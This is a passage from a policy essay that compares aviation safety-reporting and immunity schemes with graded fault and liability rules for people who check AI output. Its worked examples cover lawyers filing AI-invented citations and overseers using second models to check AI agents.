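
1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs, and was there a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If so, was the procedure workable?
4. Would an equally competent colleague have made the same mistake in the same circumstances? If so, the person is probably blameless. If not, the cause may still be poor training or selection.
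5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, retraining may help.

David Marx, whose work the guide also uses, would discipline people who consciously take an unjustified risk but not those who are merely negligent. The EU definition is stricter, because a person can be grossly negligent without noticing the risk.

### The American reporting system

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people (Christensen, 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same hill about six weeks earlier and told their own company, but the warning never reached TWA. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots were unlikely to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend them, so within months the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports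 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can report a safety problem. For example, a pilot who misreads a dial and climbs above her assigned altitude can describe the mistake on a NASA form. NASA stamps the strip that bears her name, returns it to her without keeping a copy, and removes anything else that could identify her. The FAA cannot use the report against her.

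It may still learn about the climb from radar and find that she broke the rules. If she then produces the stamped strip, the finding stands, but the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years
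- she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

Confidentiality has limits too. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators, without removing the names.

The word "inadvertent" excludes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a captain who had landed an airliner at the wrong airport in Wyoming asked for the waiver. A federal appeals court held that he did not qualify because he had been reckless. It explained that a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude because he misreads his instruments acts inadvertently, but a pilot who chooses not to consult them does not.

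### The European rules

The EU regulation, which has applied since November 2015, makes reporting compulsory for pilots, engineers, controllers, ground handlers and some other staff. Under Article 16, employers may not penalise the reporter or anyone the report mentions because of what it contains, and authorities may not use it against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Governments also may not act over an unintentional breach that they learned about only from a report.

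There are two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, where the conduct caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. The second exception sounds like gross negligence, although "disregard" could require that the person saw the risk, which would make it recklessness.

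National criminal law takes priority over the ban on government proceedings, and injured people can still sue. The United Kingdom kept a version of Article 16 after leaving the EU, under the heading *Protection of the information source*.

Denmark had passed a similar law in 2001. The three schemes differ in what they ask of reporters and what they offer in return:

| | American system | Danish law | EU regulation |
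|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | Yes | Yes, for listed staff and events |
| Who receives the report | NASA | The aviation regulator | Usually the employer, which passes it to the regulator |
| Time limit | 10 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection | No fine or suspension | No prosecution or discipline based on the report | No penalty from the employer, and limits on official proceedings |
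| Main exclusions | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, incompetence | Accidents, sabotage, negligence due to substance abuse | Wilful misconduct, extreme disregard of an obvious risk |

### What happened to reporting in Denmark

The Danish reform followed a sharp drop in reporting. Christensen, a director at the Danish regulator, recalls that in 1997 the regulator had to release the contents of safety reports under the country's freedom of information law. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996. In 2000 the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television what kept controllers from reporting, and in 2001 Parliament unanimously changed the law.

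Denmark's government presented its official account, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), at an international conference. From August 2001, failing to report was illegal, and so was disclosing a report. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 per cent. In 2002 the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds, about a quarter of them on air traffic control.

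The more famous figures are from Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, which received 15 reports in the year before the reform and 980 in the year after. They come from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation there. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* draws on his paper, and the Global Aviation Information Network reproduces his numbers.

That comparison exaggerates the change in controllers' honesty. The 15 earlier reports all seem to have concerned losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The new total included only 40 to 50 of these, so reports of them roughly tripled. Most of the other reports were about less serious events that controllers had not previously reported. Even a tripling is alarming, because if the true number of losses of separation had not changed, controllers had been leaving out about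 two-thirds of them.

Denmark also made reporting compulsory when it introduced immunity, and Naviair briefed its controllers extensively, set up a new investigation department and told people who filed reports what it had found. The Danish figures therefore don't show the effect of immunity separately from the effects of these other measures.

Better evidence comes from cases in which reporters lost protection. One is the fall in Danish reports after 1997. Another began in 1998, when a Delta airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Even so, the number of incident reports from Dutch controllers fell by half, Moxon reported in *Flight International*. A new reporting duty does not explain the change in either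 country, so fear of exposure or prosecution probably does.

Reporting has grown across the EU as well. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) counts just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. Air traffic also grew, but the Commission estimated that this growth alone would have produced a much smaller rise.

### Whether more reports mean fewer accidents

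Reports help only if somebody acts on them. Early Danish reports revealed many potential runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it should not. The regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002, and further analysis showed that the problem lay mainly with leisure flying at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen gives the yearly number of incursions in Danish private aviation:

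| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The increase in 2003 may mean that the campaign taught pilots to recognise and report incursions. The later decline is more encouraging. Pilots could have grown tired of reporting, but total reports averaged about 3,700 a year, which makes a real improvement more likely. Still, the figures cover incursions rather than accidents and are not adjusted for the amount of private flying.

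The evidence on accidents is weaker. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) gives a rate of 3.5 accidents per million flights before the regulation and 1.3 afterwards. But the rate had been falling since 2014, before the regulation applied, and airlines and regulators were also introducing other safety measures. The Commission concluded that the regulation had contributed "to some extent", but admitted it could draw no firm conclusion about the regulation's effect on accidents.

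Accident counts may never answer the question. Dekker and Laursen point out that very safe systems have too few serious events to demonstrate learning by counting them. Suppose a country averages one serious accident a year and a reform halves the risk. The country should expect two or three accidents in the next five years instead of five. But even if the reform did nothing, there would be about a one-in-four chance of three or fewer.

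### Objections

Some people who report their errors will escape penalties they deserve. The Model Penal Code's commentary, quoted in the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, argues that the threat of punishment gives people an extra reason to take care before they act. Fear of a fine can make someone adopt a habit of checking, so other scholars go too far when they reply that a person who is unaware of a risk cannot be deterred. But regulators who punish every lapse will hear about fewer of them, and the American scheme limits abuse by refusing a second waiver within five years of a finding of a violation.

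The different treatment of accidents is harder to justify. The American and Danish schemes withdraw protection after an accident, although the same slip might have caused only a near miss on another day. A scheme that graded people purely by fault would ignore that luck. The practical defence is that investigators will hear about a crash anyway, so they have less need to offer protection in exchange for a report.

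Another difficulty is that whoever draws the line between ordinary and gross negligence already knows what went wrong, which makes the risk look more obvious than it did at the time. Reason's fourth question, what a competent colleague would have done, is meant to correct for this, but the colleague also knows the outcome and may be reluctant to condemn a friend. The question could also excuse everyone in a workplace that has slipped into a dangerous habit. Perhaps few cases are close to the line, but a controller deciding whether to report cannot rule out that hers is one of them.

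Prosecutors are not always bound either. The EU regulation encourages aviation authorities to agree with judicial authorities on how to handle reports, but the European Commission found some form of arrangement in only seven member states. It also identified 11 that had failed to appoint the body meant to enforce the protections. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew of such a body in their own country, and the protections are unlikely to persuade staff to report if staff don't know about them.

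Employers can undermine trust even when no one is prosecuted. The European Commission could not tell whether organisations were following their own just culture rules, and some industry representatives described incidents that seemed to directly contradict just culture principles.

### Which conditions hold for people who use AI

One of aviation's advantages was its small, licensed workforce. Denmark had just over 6,000 aviation licences, and Naviair could brief all its controllers in groups twice a year. Licensing also lets the regulator bargain by promising not to suspend a licence. Lawyers and doctors are licensed too, though there are far more of them. An office worker who approves an AI agent's requests usually has no licence and probably fears her manager most, so a regulator's promise would have to bind her employer as well.

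Independent radar and voice recordings also helped. Investigators could use them to check a controller's account, and controllers who stayed silent risked the incident coming to light anyway. An AI agent's logs can serve the same purpose if the deployer keeps them and cannot alter them, though they may not show whether an overseer read a request before approving it. A lawyer's conversation with a chatbot may be stored in a personal account that she can delete, although an opponent can easily discover an invented citation.

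The third advantage was a recipient that reporters could trust. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it says its reviewers include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics. In Denmark the regulator itself received the reports, but the law prevented it from using them against the reporter. Most people who use AI have neither a neutral recipient nor that legal protection. A lawyer who discovers an invented case in her own filing must tell the judge who can sanction her, and the judge decides whether to treat her more leniently for her candour.

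Reports of near misses would be particularly useful. A lawyer who catches an AI-invented case before filing has done nothing wrong, but she usually has no central body to tell. Hundreds of such reports could show which tools fail at which tasks, but somebody would have to analyse them and reply to the lawyers who sent them. Even in European aviation, 23 of 25 industry representatives told the Commission that it was unclear what happened to reports after they reached the authorities.

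The American waiver would also cover fewer mistakes with AI than it might seem. Under the reasoning in *Ferguson*, a lawyer who looks up a citation and misreads the result acts inadvertently, but one who decides not to look it up does not. Most lawyers courts have sanctioned over invented cases had not looked them up.

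## Would graded fault standards improve the checking of AI?

Aviation's waivers encourage people to admit mistakes after they happen, but a penalty has to work earlier, by giving people a reason to check. Whether it does depends on how much work the check takes, how often it finds an error, and how likely anyone is to notice if the person skips it. A simple model of one lawyer's decision shows how these factors combine, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured most of them.

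### A five-minute check

Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to confirm that a case exists and contains the words quoted from it. Her time is worth $200 an hour, so the check costs $16.67. Her AI tool invents 2 per cent of its citations, and her check catches every one of them. Checking is worthwhile for everyone involved, taken together, if a false citation does more harm than

$16.67 ÷ 0.02 ≈ $833

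This is the Hand formula rearranged. Fee awards give a rough idea of the harm. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), which Rodriguez describes, a lawyer used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and filed eleven documents containing 28 false or misleading citations. The court ordered the firms on his side to pay the defendants $23,495.90, or about $839 per citation, not counting the judge's time or the damage to his own client's case.

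The lawyer pays for the check, while other people suffer most of the harm. A penalty gives her a reason to care about them, but only if someone notices the error. If opponents and judges catch 30 per cent of false citations, checking pays when the penalty for each one exceeds

$16.67 ÷ (0.02 × 0.30) ≈ $2,778

The penalty includes everything she would lose, such as fines, legal fees and the value of her reputation. Making her pay only for the harm may not be enough to make her check. If a false citation does $2,000 of harm, each check prevents $40 of harm on average and costs $16.67. But if she skips it, she can expect to pay only $12 in compensation, which is less than the check costs.

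Now suppose a court can punish her only if it also proves that she was aware of the risk, and that it has the evidence in a quarter of the cases it detects. The penalty must then exceed

$16.67 ÷ (0.02 × 0.30 × 0.25) ≈ $11,111

Better AI raises all these thresholds. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a check is worthwhile only if a false citation does more harm than

$16.67 ÷ 0.001 = $16,670

and the penalty needed to make her check, without proof of awareness, rises to about $55,600. A firm that files 20,000 citations a year might then check 3,000 at random instead of all of them. It would save about $283,000 and let through about 17 false citations. It should find about three false ones in the sample, and a dozen would be a warning that the tool had got worse.

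Judges are unlikely to accept a brief in which only a sample of the citations was checked, so making checks cheaper is a better answer. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who tracks invented citations, has built an automated reference checker. If software could look up a citation in an official database for 50 cents, the harm threshold at an error rate of 0.1 per cent would fall from $16,670 to $500.

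Looking up a case is also the easiest part of the job. A Ninth Circuit panel, quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, said that a competent lawyer cannot stop after confirming that the citations are real and roughly relevant, but "must also read and reason". Reading takes much longer than five minutes, so it must prevent greater harm to justify the time.

### Four liability rules

If a check catches every false citation, only a lawyer who has not checked will file one, so negligence and strict liability have the same effect. They differ when checks miss some, so suppose a check catches nine false citations in ten. Under strict liability, a careful lawyer still pays for the tenth if someone notices it. Checking therefore saves her less, and the penalty must rise to about $3,090 to make it worthwhile. Under negligence, she is not liable for the tenth if she took reasonable care, so $2,778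 is still enough.

Strict liability has a different advantage. Because a lawyer must pay for errors even if she checked carefully, she has more reason than under negligence to buy a more accurate tool, or to do without AI when it adds little.

A graded rule could impose $2,000 for any false citation she carelessly failed to check, and more if she was aware of the risk. If courts can prove awareness in a quarter of cases, the extra penalty must be at least

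($2,778 − $2,000) ÷ 0.25 ≈ $3,110

The most blameworthy lawyers would then pay about $5,110, less than half of what a pure recklessness rule requires.

| Rule | What a court must establish | Penalty at which checking pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | She filed a false citation | $2,778 | Careful people pay when a check fails |
| Negligence | She did not take reasonable care | $2,778 | Courts may judge care with hindsight |
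| Subjective recklessness | She knew of the risk and ignored it | $11,111 | Ignorance becomes a defence |
| Graded mix | Carelessness, with an extra penalty for awareness | $2,000, rising to $5,110 | Courts must distinguish the grades |

These penalties are based on a check that catches every error, a 2 per cent error rate and a 30 per cent chance of detection. For invented citations, an objective recklessness rule like the one in *Safeco* would work much like a negligence rule, because the risk is now obvious. It would be less effective against a new kind of error that few people had heard of.

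### The reward for not looking

A subjective test gives people a reason to avoid learning about risks. Suppose one lawyer attends her firm's training on hallucinations, and her awareness of the risk could then be proved in court half the time. Her colleague skips the training, and his awareness could be proved only one time in twenty. If the penalty is $11,111, an unchecked citation costs her $33 on average and him about $3. She will pay $16.67 for a check and he won't, so he saves money by skipping the training.

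*United States v. Cohen* shows how this can happen. The lawyer escaped sanctions because he had not acted in bad faith. Rodriguez explains that the lawyer received the invented cases from his client, Michael Cohen, and assumed that another lawyer with an excellent reputation had found them. His defence would have been much weaker if he had asked where the cases came from, learned that nobody had checked them and filed them anyway. A federal court in Virginia later relied on *Cohen* when it declined to sanction another lawyer.

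The doctrine of wilful blindness should remove this reward, but does so only in extreme cases. Under *Global-Tech*, failing to ask a question is not usually enough, and even the Model Penal Code requires awareness of a high probability. A lawyer whose tool is right 98 per cent of the time has no reason to think any particular citation is probably false.

A court might instead consider the brief as a whole. With 50 citations and independent errors, the chance that at least one is false is

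1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

which could perhaps count as a high probability. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent it would be only 5 per cent. Wilful blindness therefore suits someone who avoids confirming a specific suspicion better than someone who ignores a machine's known error rate. Negligence deals with both more simply, because ignorance is no excuse if a reasonable person would have known.

### Hindsight and over-checking

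Hindsight hardly affects cases about invented citations, because a lawyer should make the same five-minute check in every case. Hindsight matters more when an overseer has to choose what to check. If she samples a tenth of an AI agent's routine changes and one she didn't check turns out badly, that change may look suspicious to a judge who already knows the result.

Htin argues that AI makes this problem worse. When a steel bolt breaks, an engineer can usually work out why and say what a professional should have foreseen. When a neural network fails, even its developers may be unable to explain why, and a court may treat the accident itself as proof of carelessness. Negligence would then work like strict liability, and overseers would have a reason to check far too much.

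If the error rate is 0.1 per cent and a false citation does $5,000 of harm, each check prevents only $5 of harm on average. A lawyer facing a $60,000 penalty would still check every citation, and on a brief with 40 citations her client would pay $667 to prevent $200 of expected harm. Someone who oversees an agent has limited attention as well as limited money, so checking harmless requests leaves less time for dangerous ones.

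Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance what checks they expect. Htin would treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, and notes that Texas already protects AI developers who follow the US government's framework for managing AI risks. Companies may document their procedures without checking much, so the standard should require evidence that the checks find errors.

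### Defendants who cannot pay

Large penalties don't work on people who cannot pay them. Steven Shavell made this point in a 1986 paper, which Bauer cites along with a 1983 paper by John Summers. When a defendant's assets are smaller than the harm, the defendant can lose no more than those assets, whatever sum the court awards.

Suppose a court can reach only $5,000 of a lawyer's money. If she faced a recklessness penalty of $11,111, she would pay only $5,000. Skipping a check would then cost her $7.50 on average, so she would not spend $16.67 on the check. But she could pay a negligence penalty of $2,778 in full. A rule that is harder to prove needs a larger penalty, so it has less effect on people with little money.

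This covers many of the people who file invented citations. A Stanford CIS review of 114 American cases involving lawyers found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms. People without a lawyer account for even more cases but seldom pay anything. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that American courts had fined at least 24 of them since the second half of 2023 over their use of AI.

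Courts and regulators can instead suspend a lawyer's licence, require supervision, or refuse to consider a document until someone has verified its citations. Insurance also helps, because an insurer can pay more than most lawyers can and can charge a higher premium to a firm that does not check. But Bauer points out that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A firm without cover would have to pay from its own funds.

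### What case counts can show

Charlotin's database records court decisions that discuss AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that it contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year. In *Fletcher*, Elrod cited its count of 239 American cases involving lawyers as of February 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026.

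The American figures grew especially fast. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts 11 cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to 27 July. Lawyers were responsible for 208 of the 2025 cases and 256 of the 2026 cases. Courts had been sanctioning lawyers since *Mata*, and Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions failed to deter them.

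Case counts alone cannot establish that. They depend on how many people use AI, how often they leave errors in, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 5 per cent contain a false citation, and courts record a tenth of those. The database gains

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 50 cases

The next year lawyers file 60,000 such documents, only 2 per cent contain a false citation, and courts record 30 per cent of those. The database gains

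60,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 360 cases

The count has risen sevenfold although lawyers have become much more careful.

Some of these changes occurred. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that people representing themselves filed 27,370 federal lawsuits in 2023 and 41,490 in 2025. Judges and opponents also became more alert to invented cases. We can't tell from counts how many more lawyers would have skipped the check if nobody had punished the first who did.

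The same caution applies to the recent fall in cases. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI, which would reduce errors even if nobody checked more carefully. Part of the fall may also reflect a delay in finding cases. Vaquill (2026) recorded 2,184 cases on 12 October, so the database grew by 150 in the next six weeks. That is more than the 117 listed for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

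Britain has a smaller collection with similar limits. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64 per cent of the entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18 per cent as involving lawyers. Lee cautions that these figures do not show which group makes more errors, because that would require knowing how many documents each group filed with AI.

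Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the American cases with about 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and finds roughly one documented hallucination for every 41,000. This rate is low partly because it includes lawsuits in which nobody used AI and omits false citations that nobody caught.

Researchers could measure deterrence better by checking filings directly. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Journals and the websites that host early drafts caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit could compare random samples of briefs from courts that require bad faith and courts that don't, before and after a change in the rules.

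### Certainty, severity and speed

Rodriguez draws on a theory that punishment deters people when it is certain, severe and swift. The proposed amendments to Rule 11 are meant to make punishment more certain through an objective standard, more severe through easier fee awards, and swifter by removing the safe harbour.

Certainty looks like the weakest of the three at present. Langham reports 97 monetary sanctions in the United States in 2025. Even if all of them fell on lawyers, fewer than half of the 208 lawyers caught that year paid anything. Their fines would have to average about $6,000 for each false citation to create the same incentive as $2,778 imposed on every lawyer caught. The most common range was $1,000 to $5,000, and a single fine often covers several citations. At the example's 2 per cent error rate and 30 per cent detection rate, the typical fine is too small unless the fear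 of embarrassment or professional discipline makes up the difference.

A few lawyers have paid much more. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* puts American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000 or more. One lawyer's case in Oregon accounted for $109,700 of this, and a Sixth Circuit fine for $30,000. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to take care over what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations". A lawyer who reads about these cases can reasonably conclude that being caught leads to either a heavy penalty or just a warning.

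In the example, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size, and a higher chance has the advantage of working on people with little money. Opposing lawyers can help to raise that chance. In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers had not alerted the court to the citations. The ABA Journal reports that judges have since criticised lawyers more strongly for such failures. If this criticism led to enough checking to raise detection from 30 to 60 per cent, the penalty needed would fall from $2,778 to $1,389.

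Checking quickly also limits the harm. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), which Rodriguez describes, a Georgia judge signed an order that a husband's lawyer had written in a divorce case. The order relied on cases that did not exist, and the wife had to appeal. A court's filing system could check citations automatically within minutes and return the document before a judge read it.

The theory assumes that people weigh the consequences before they act. If someone trusts a machine without thinking, penalties may change their behavior only indirectly, by leading their firm to train its staff or block a filing until someone has opened every cited case.

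### When AI checks AI

In scalable oversight, using a second AI model to check the first is reasonable care only if the second model reduces the danger and no more independent check is easily available. For example, a lawyer who asks another chatbot whether a case exists has chosen a poor check, because she could easily look the case up herself.

A deployer needs the error rate for its own tool and task, and the share of errors the checker misses, because published rates may not apply to it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that search for documents before they answer. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Their rates are shares of answers, whereas the 2 per cent in the example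 is a share of citations, and the tools have changed since the study.

Suppose an AI agent sends 10,000 messages overnight and 100 contain a serious mistake. A second model catches 90 of these, misses the other 10, and also flags 3 per cent of the good messages (297). A person can review the 387 flagged messages in about six and a half hours, at a minute each.

Now suppose the two models share half of their errors, so the checker misses 50 of the bad messages for the same reason the agent got them wrong. It catches 45 of the other 50, so 55 serious mistakes get through. The overseer sees fewer warnings than before, which may look like an improvement. Adding a third model with the same weakness would not reduce the missed mistakes below 50.

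Reading a random sample of the unflagged messages would help to reveal bad ones the checker missed. If 55 bad messages remain, a sample of 300 has about an 82 per cent chance of containing at least one. If ten remain, the chance is about 27 per cent. After several nights of sampling, the overseer would have a good idea of how many the checker was missing. The deployer should also plant known mistakes and see how many the checker finds, though real mistakes may be harder to spot.

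Shared errors weaken deterrence too. Bauer models a contract in which a provider promises to pay if its work fails. The client can enforce the promise only by proving the failure, which becomes harder when the AI used to verify the work relies on the same underlying model as the AI that produced it:

chance of proving a failure = basic chance × (1 − dependence × shared errors)

Dependence is the extent to which the two systems use the same model, from 0 to 1, and shared errors is the proportion of mistakes they have in common. Suppose opponents and judges check citations with the same AI that lawyers use to write briefs, so dependence is 1, and suppose shared errors is 0.5. The chance of catching a false citation falls from 30 to 15 per cent, and the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile doubles to about $5,560.

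A database lookup largely avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a model's judgement. For work that can't be checked this way, a deployer can choose a checker from a different developer, although different models may still share some errors. Another difficulty, Bauer notes, is that researchers disagree about how much agreement to expect from independent models. Two good checkers will agree on most easy cases even if they share no faults.

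*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, offers a useful way to decide how much human attention a task needs. It distinguishes work that a machine can verify reliably, such as a mathematical proof, from open-ended work that needs expensive human oversight. It also proposes stricter limits on irreversible actions. A second model might therefore be enough to check a draft, but a person should still approve its release if a mistake would be serious.

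They add that companies need to find out how many agents one expert can supervise without too much fatigue or error, just as employers decide how many workers to put under one manager. A company that uses AI checkers mainly to give each overseer more agents may not improve its oversight.

### Faults that no person could catch

Sometimes the agent, the checker and a careful overseer will all miss a fault. Punishing the overseer then achieves nothing, because no practical check would have caught the fault. Htin argues that a regulator who requires people to do a task they cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty.

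Htin would shift much of the responsibility to the developer. If an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised process for managing risks. This follows Guido Calabresi's principle that the person who can prevent harm most cheaply should be liable for it. A developer can build in a warning about uncertain results once, while without one, thousands of customers would each have to find a substitute.

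Under the proposal, if the developer did everything properly, the presumption would fail and the victim would bear the loss. Htin prefers this to strict liability, which could discourage innovation and open-source development. Htin also observes that the law has often begun with strict liability for a new technology and moved towards negligence as people learned to manage its risks.

That history supports starting with strict liability for harms that nobody can catch. Suppose that each year an agent earns a company $50,000 after expenses but causes outsiders an average of $80,000 in harm that no reasonable check would prevent. Under negligence, the company can keep the profit unless using the agent at all was careless. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm, which gives it a reason to stop using the agent or restrict it to safer work.

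The company that deploys the agent is usually best placed to pay the victim first, because it decides whether the agent is worth the risk and is easier for outsiders to identify. It could then recover the money from the developer if the fault was in the model.

### The case for grading fault

Graded penalties can give people a reason to admit mistakes. Suppose courts catch 30 per cent of false citations and impose a $2,778 penalty for each one they catch. A lawyer who discovers a false citation after filing it would pay $833 on average if she said nothing, so she has no financial reason to report it unless the penalty for a reported error is below $833. If the penalty for a concealed error is $10,000, and courts can always prove concealment when they catch the error, saying nothing costs her $3,000 on average, so she would do better to report the error and pay $2,778.

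If courts can prove concealment in only a quarter of the cases they catch, and impose $2,778 in the rest, staying silent costs about $1,375 on average. Courts would then have to offer a lower penalty for an early admission. The Ninth Circuit panel that Steptoe quotes wrote that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI". That is true only if judges punish denial much more harshly than an honest mistake.

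Proportionate penalties may make punishment more certain as well as fairer. The 1983 version of Rule 11 adopted an objective standard partly because judges had been reluctant to impose sanctions. Judges are more likely to punish an ordinary lapse if they can choose a modest penalty than if they must either end a career or do nothing.

Checking AI also requires people who are willing to do it. Suppose an employee approves 50,000 requests a year, and one in 10,000 contains a fault that she could not have found and that causes a $20,000 loss. If she were personally liable for every loss, she could expect to owe $100,000 a year despite doing her job well. Few sensible people would accept the job on those terms, but people might accept responsibility for ignoring a warning or approving a deletion without reading it.

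### The case against it

The lines between grades of fault are vague. American judges have described similar failures to check citations as negligent, reckless, tantamount to bad faith and intentional. If the choice of grade changes the penalty from $2,000 to $5,110, lawyers will spend time and money arguing about it. The dispute matters less if everyone who carelessly skipped the check pays the basic penalty, because the court then needs to consider the lawyer's state of mind only when deciding whether to add to it.

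Courts may also use grading as an excuse for leniency, deciding that most people who trust a machine meant well and reducing the basic penalty until it no longer makes checking worthwhile. If the basic penalty fell from $2,000 to $1,000, the extra penalty for awareness would have to rise from about $3,110 to about $7,110 to compensate. A graded system should therefore add penalties for awareness and concealment, keep the basic penalty high enough to make people check, and give discounts only for self-reporting.

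The most serious objection is that grading fault directs attention to the individual overseer and away from the people who designed her job. Htin describes social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child comes to harm, and for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates. A careful inquiry into what the social worker was thinking would not reveal whether the software was fit to use.

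Courts can meet part of this objection by applying the same grades to managers and companies, but the law would also have to treat failure to test an AI checker as a serious breach in itself. Otherwise, grading would reward companies for not looking, just as subjective tests of fault reward lawyers. If a company tested its AI checker, found that it missed half of the serious mistakes and used it anyway, the results could prove recklessness, and a company could avoid producing that evidence by never running the test.
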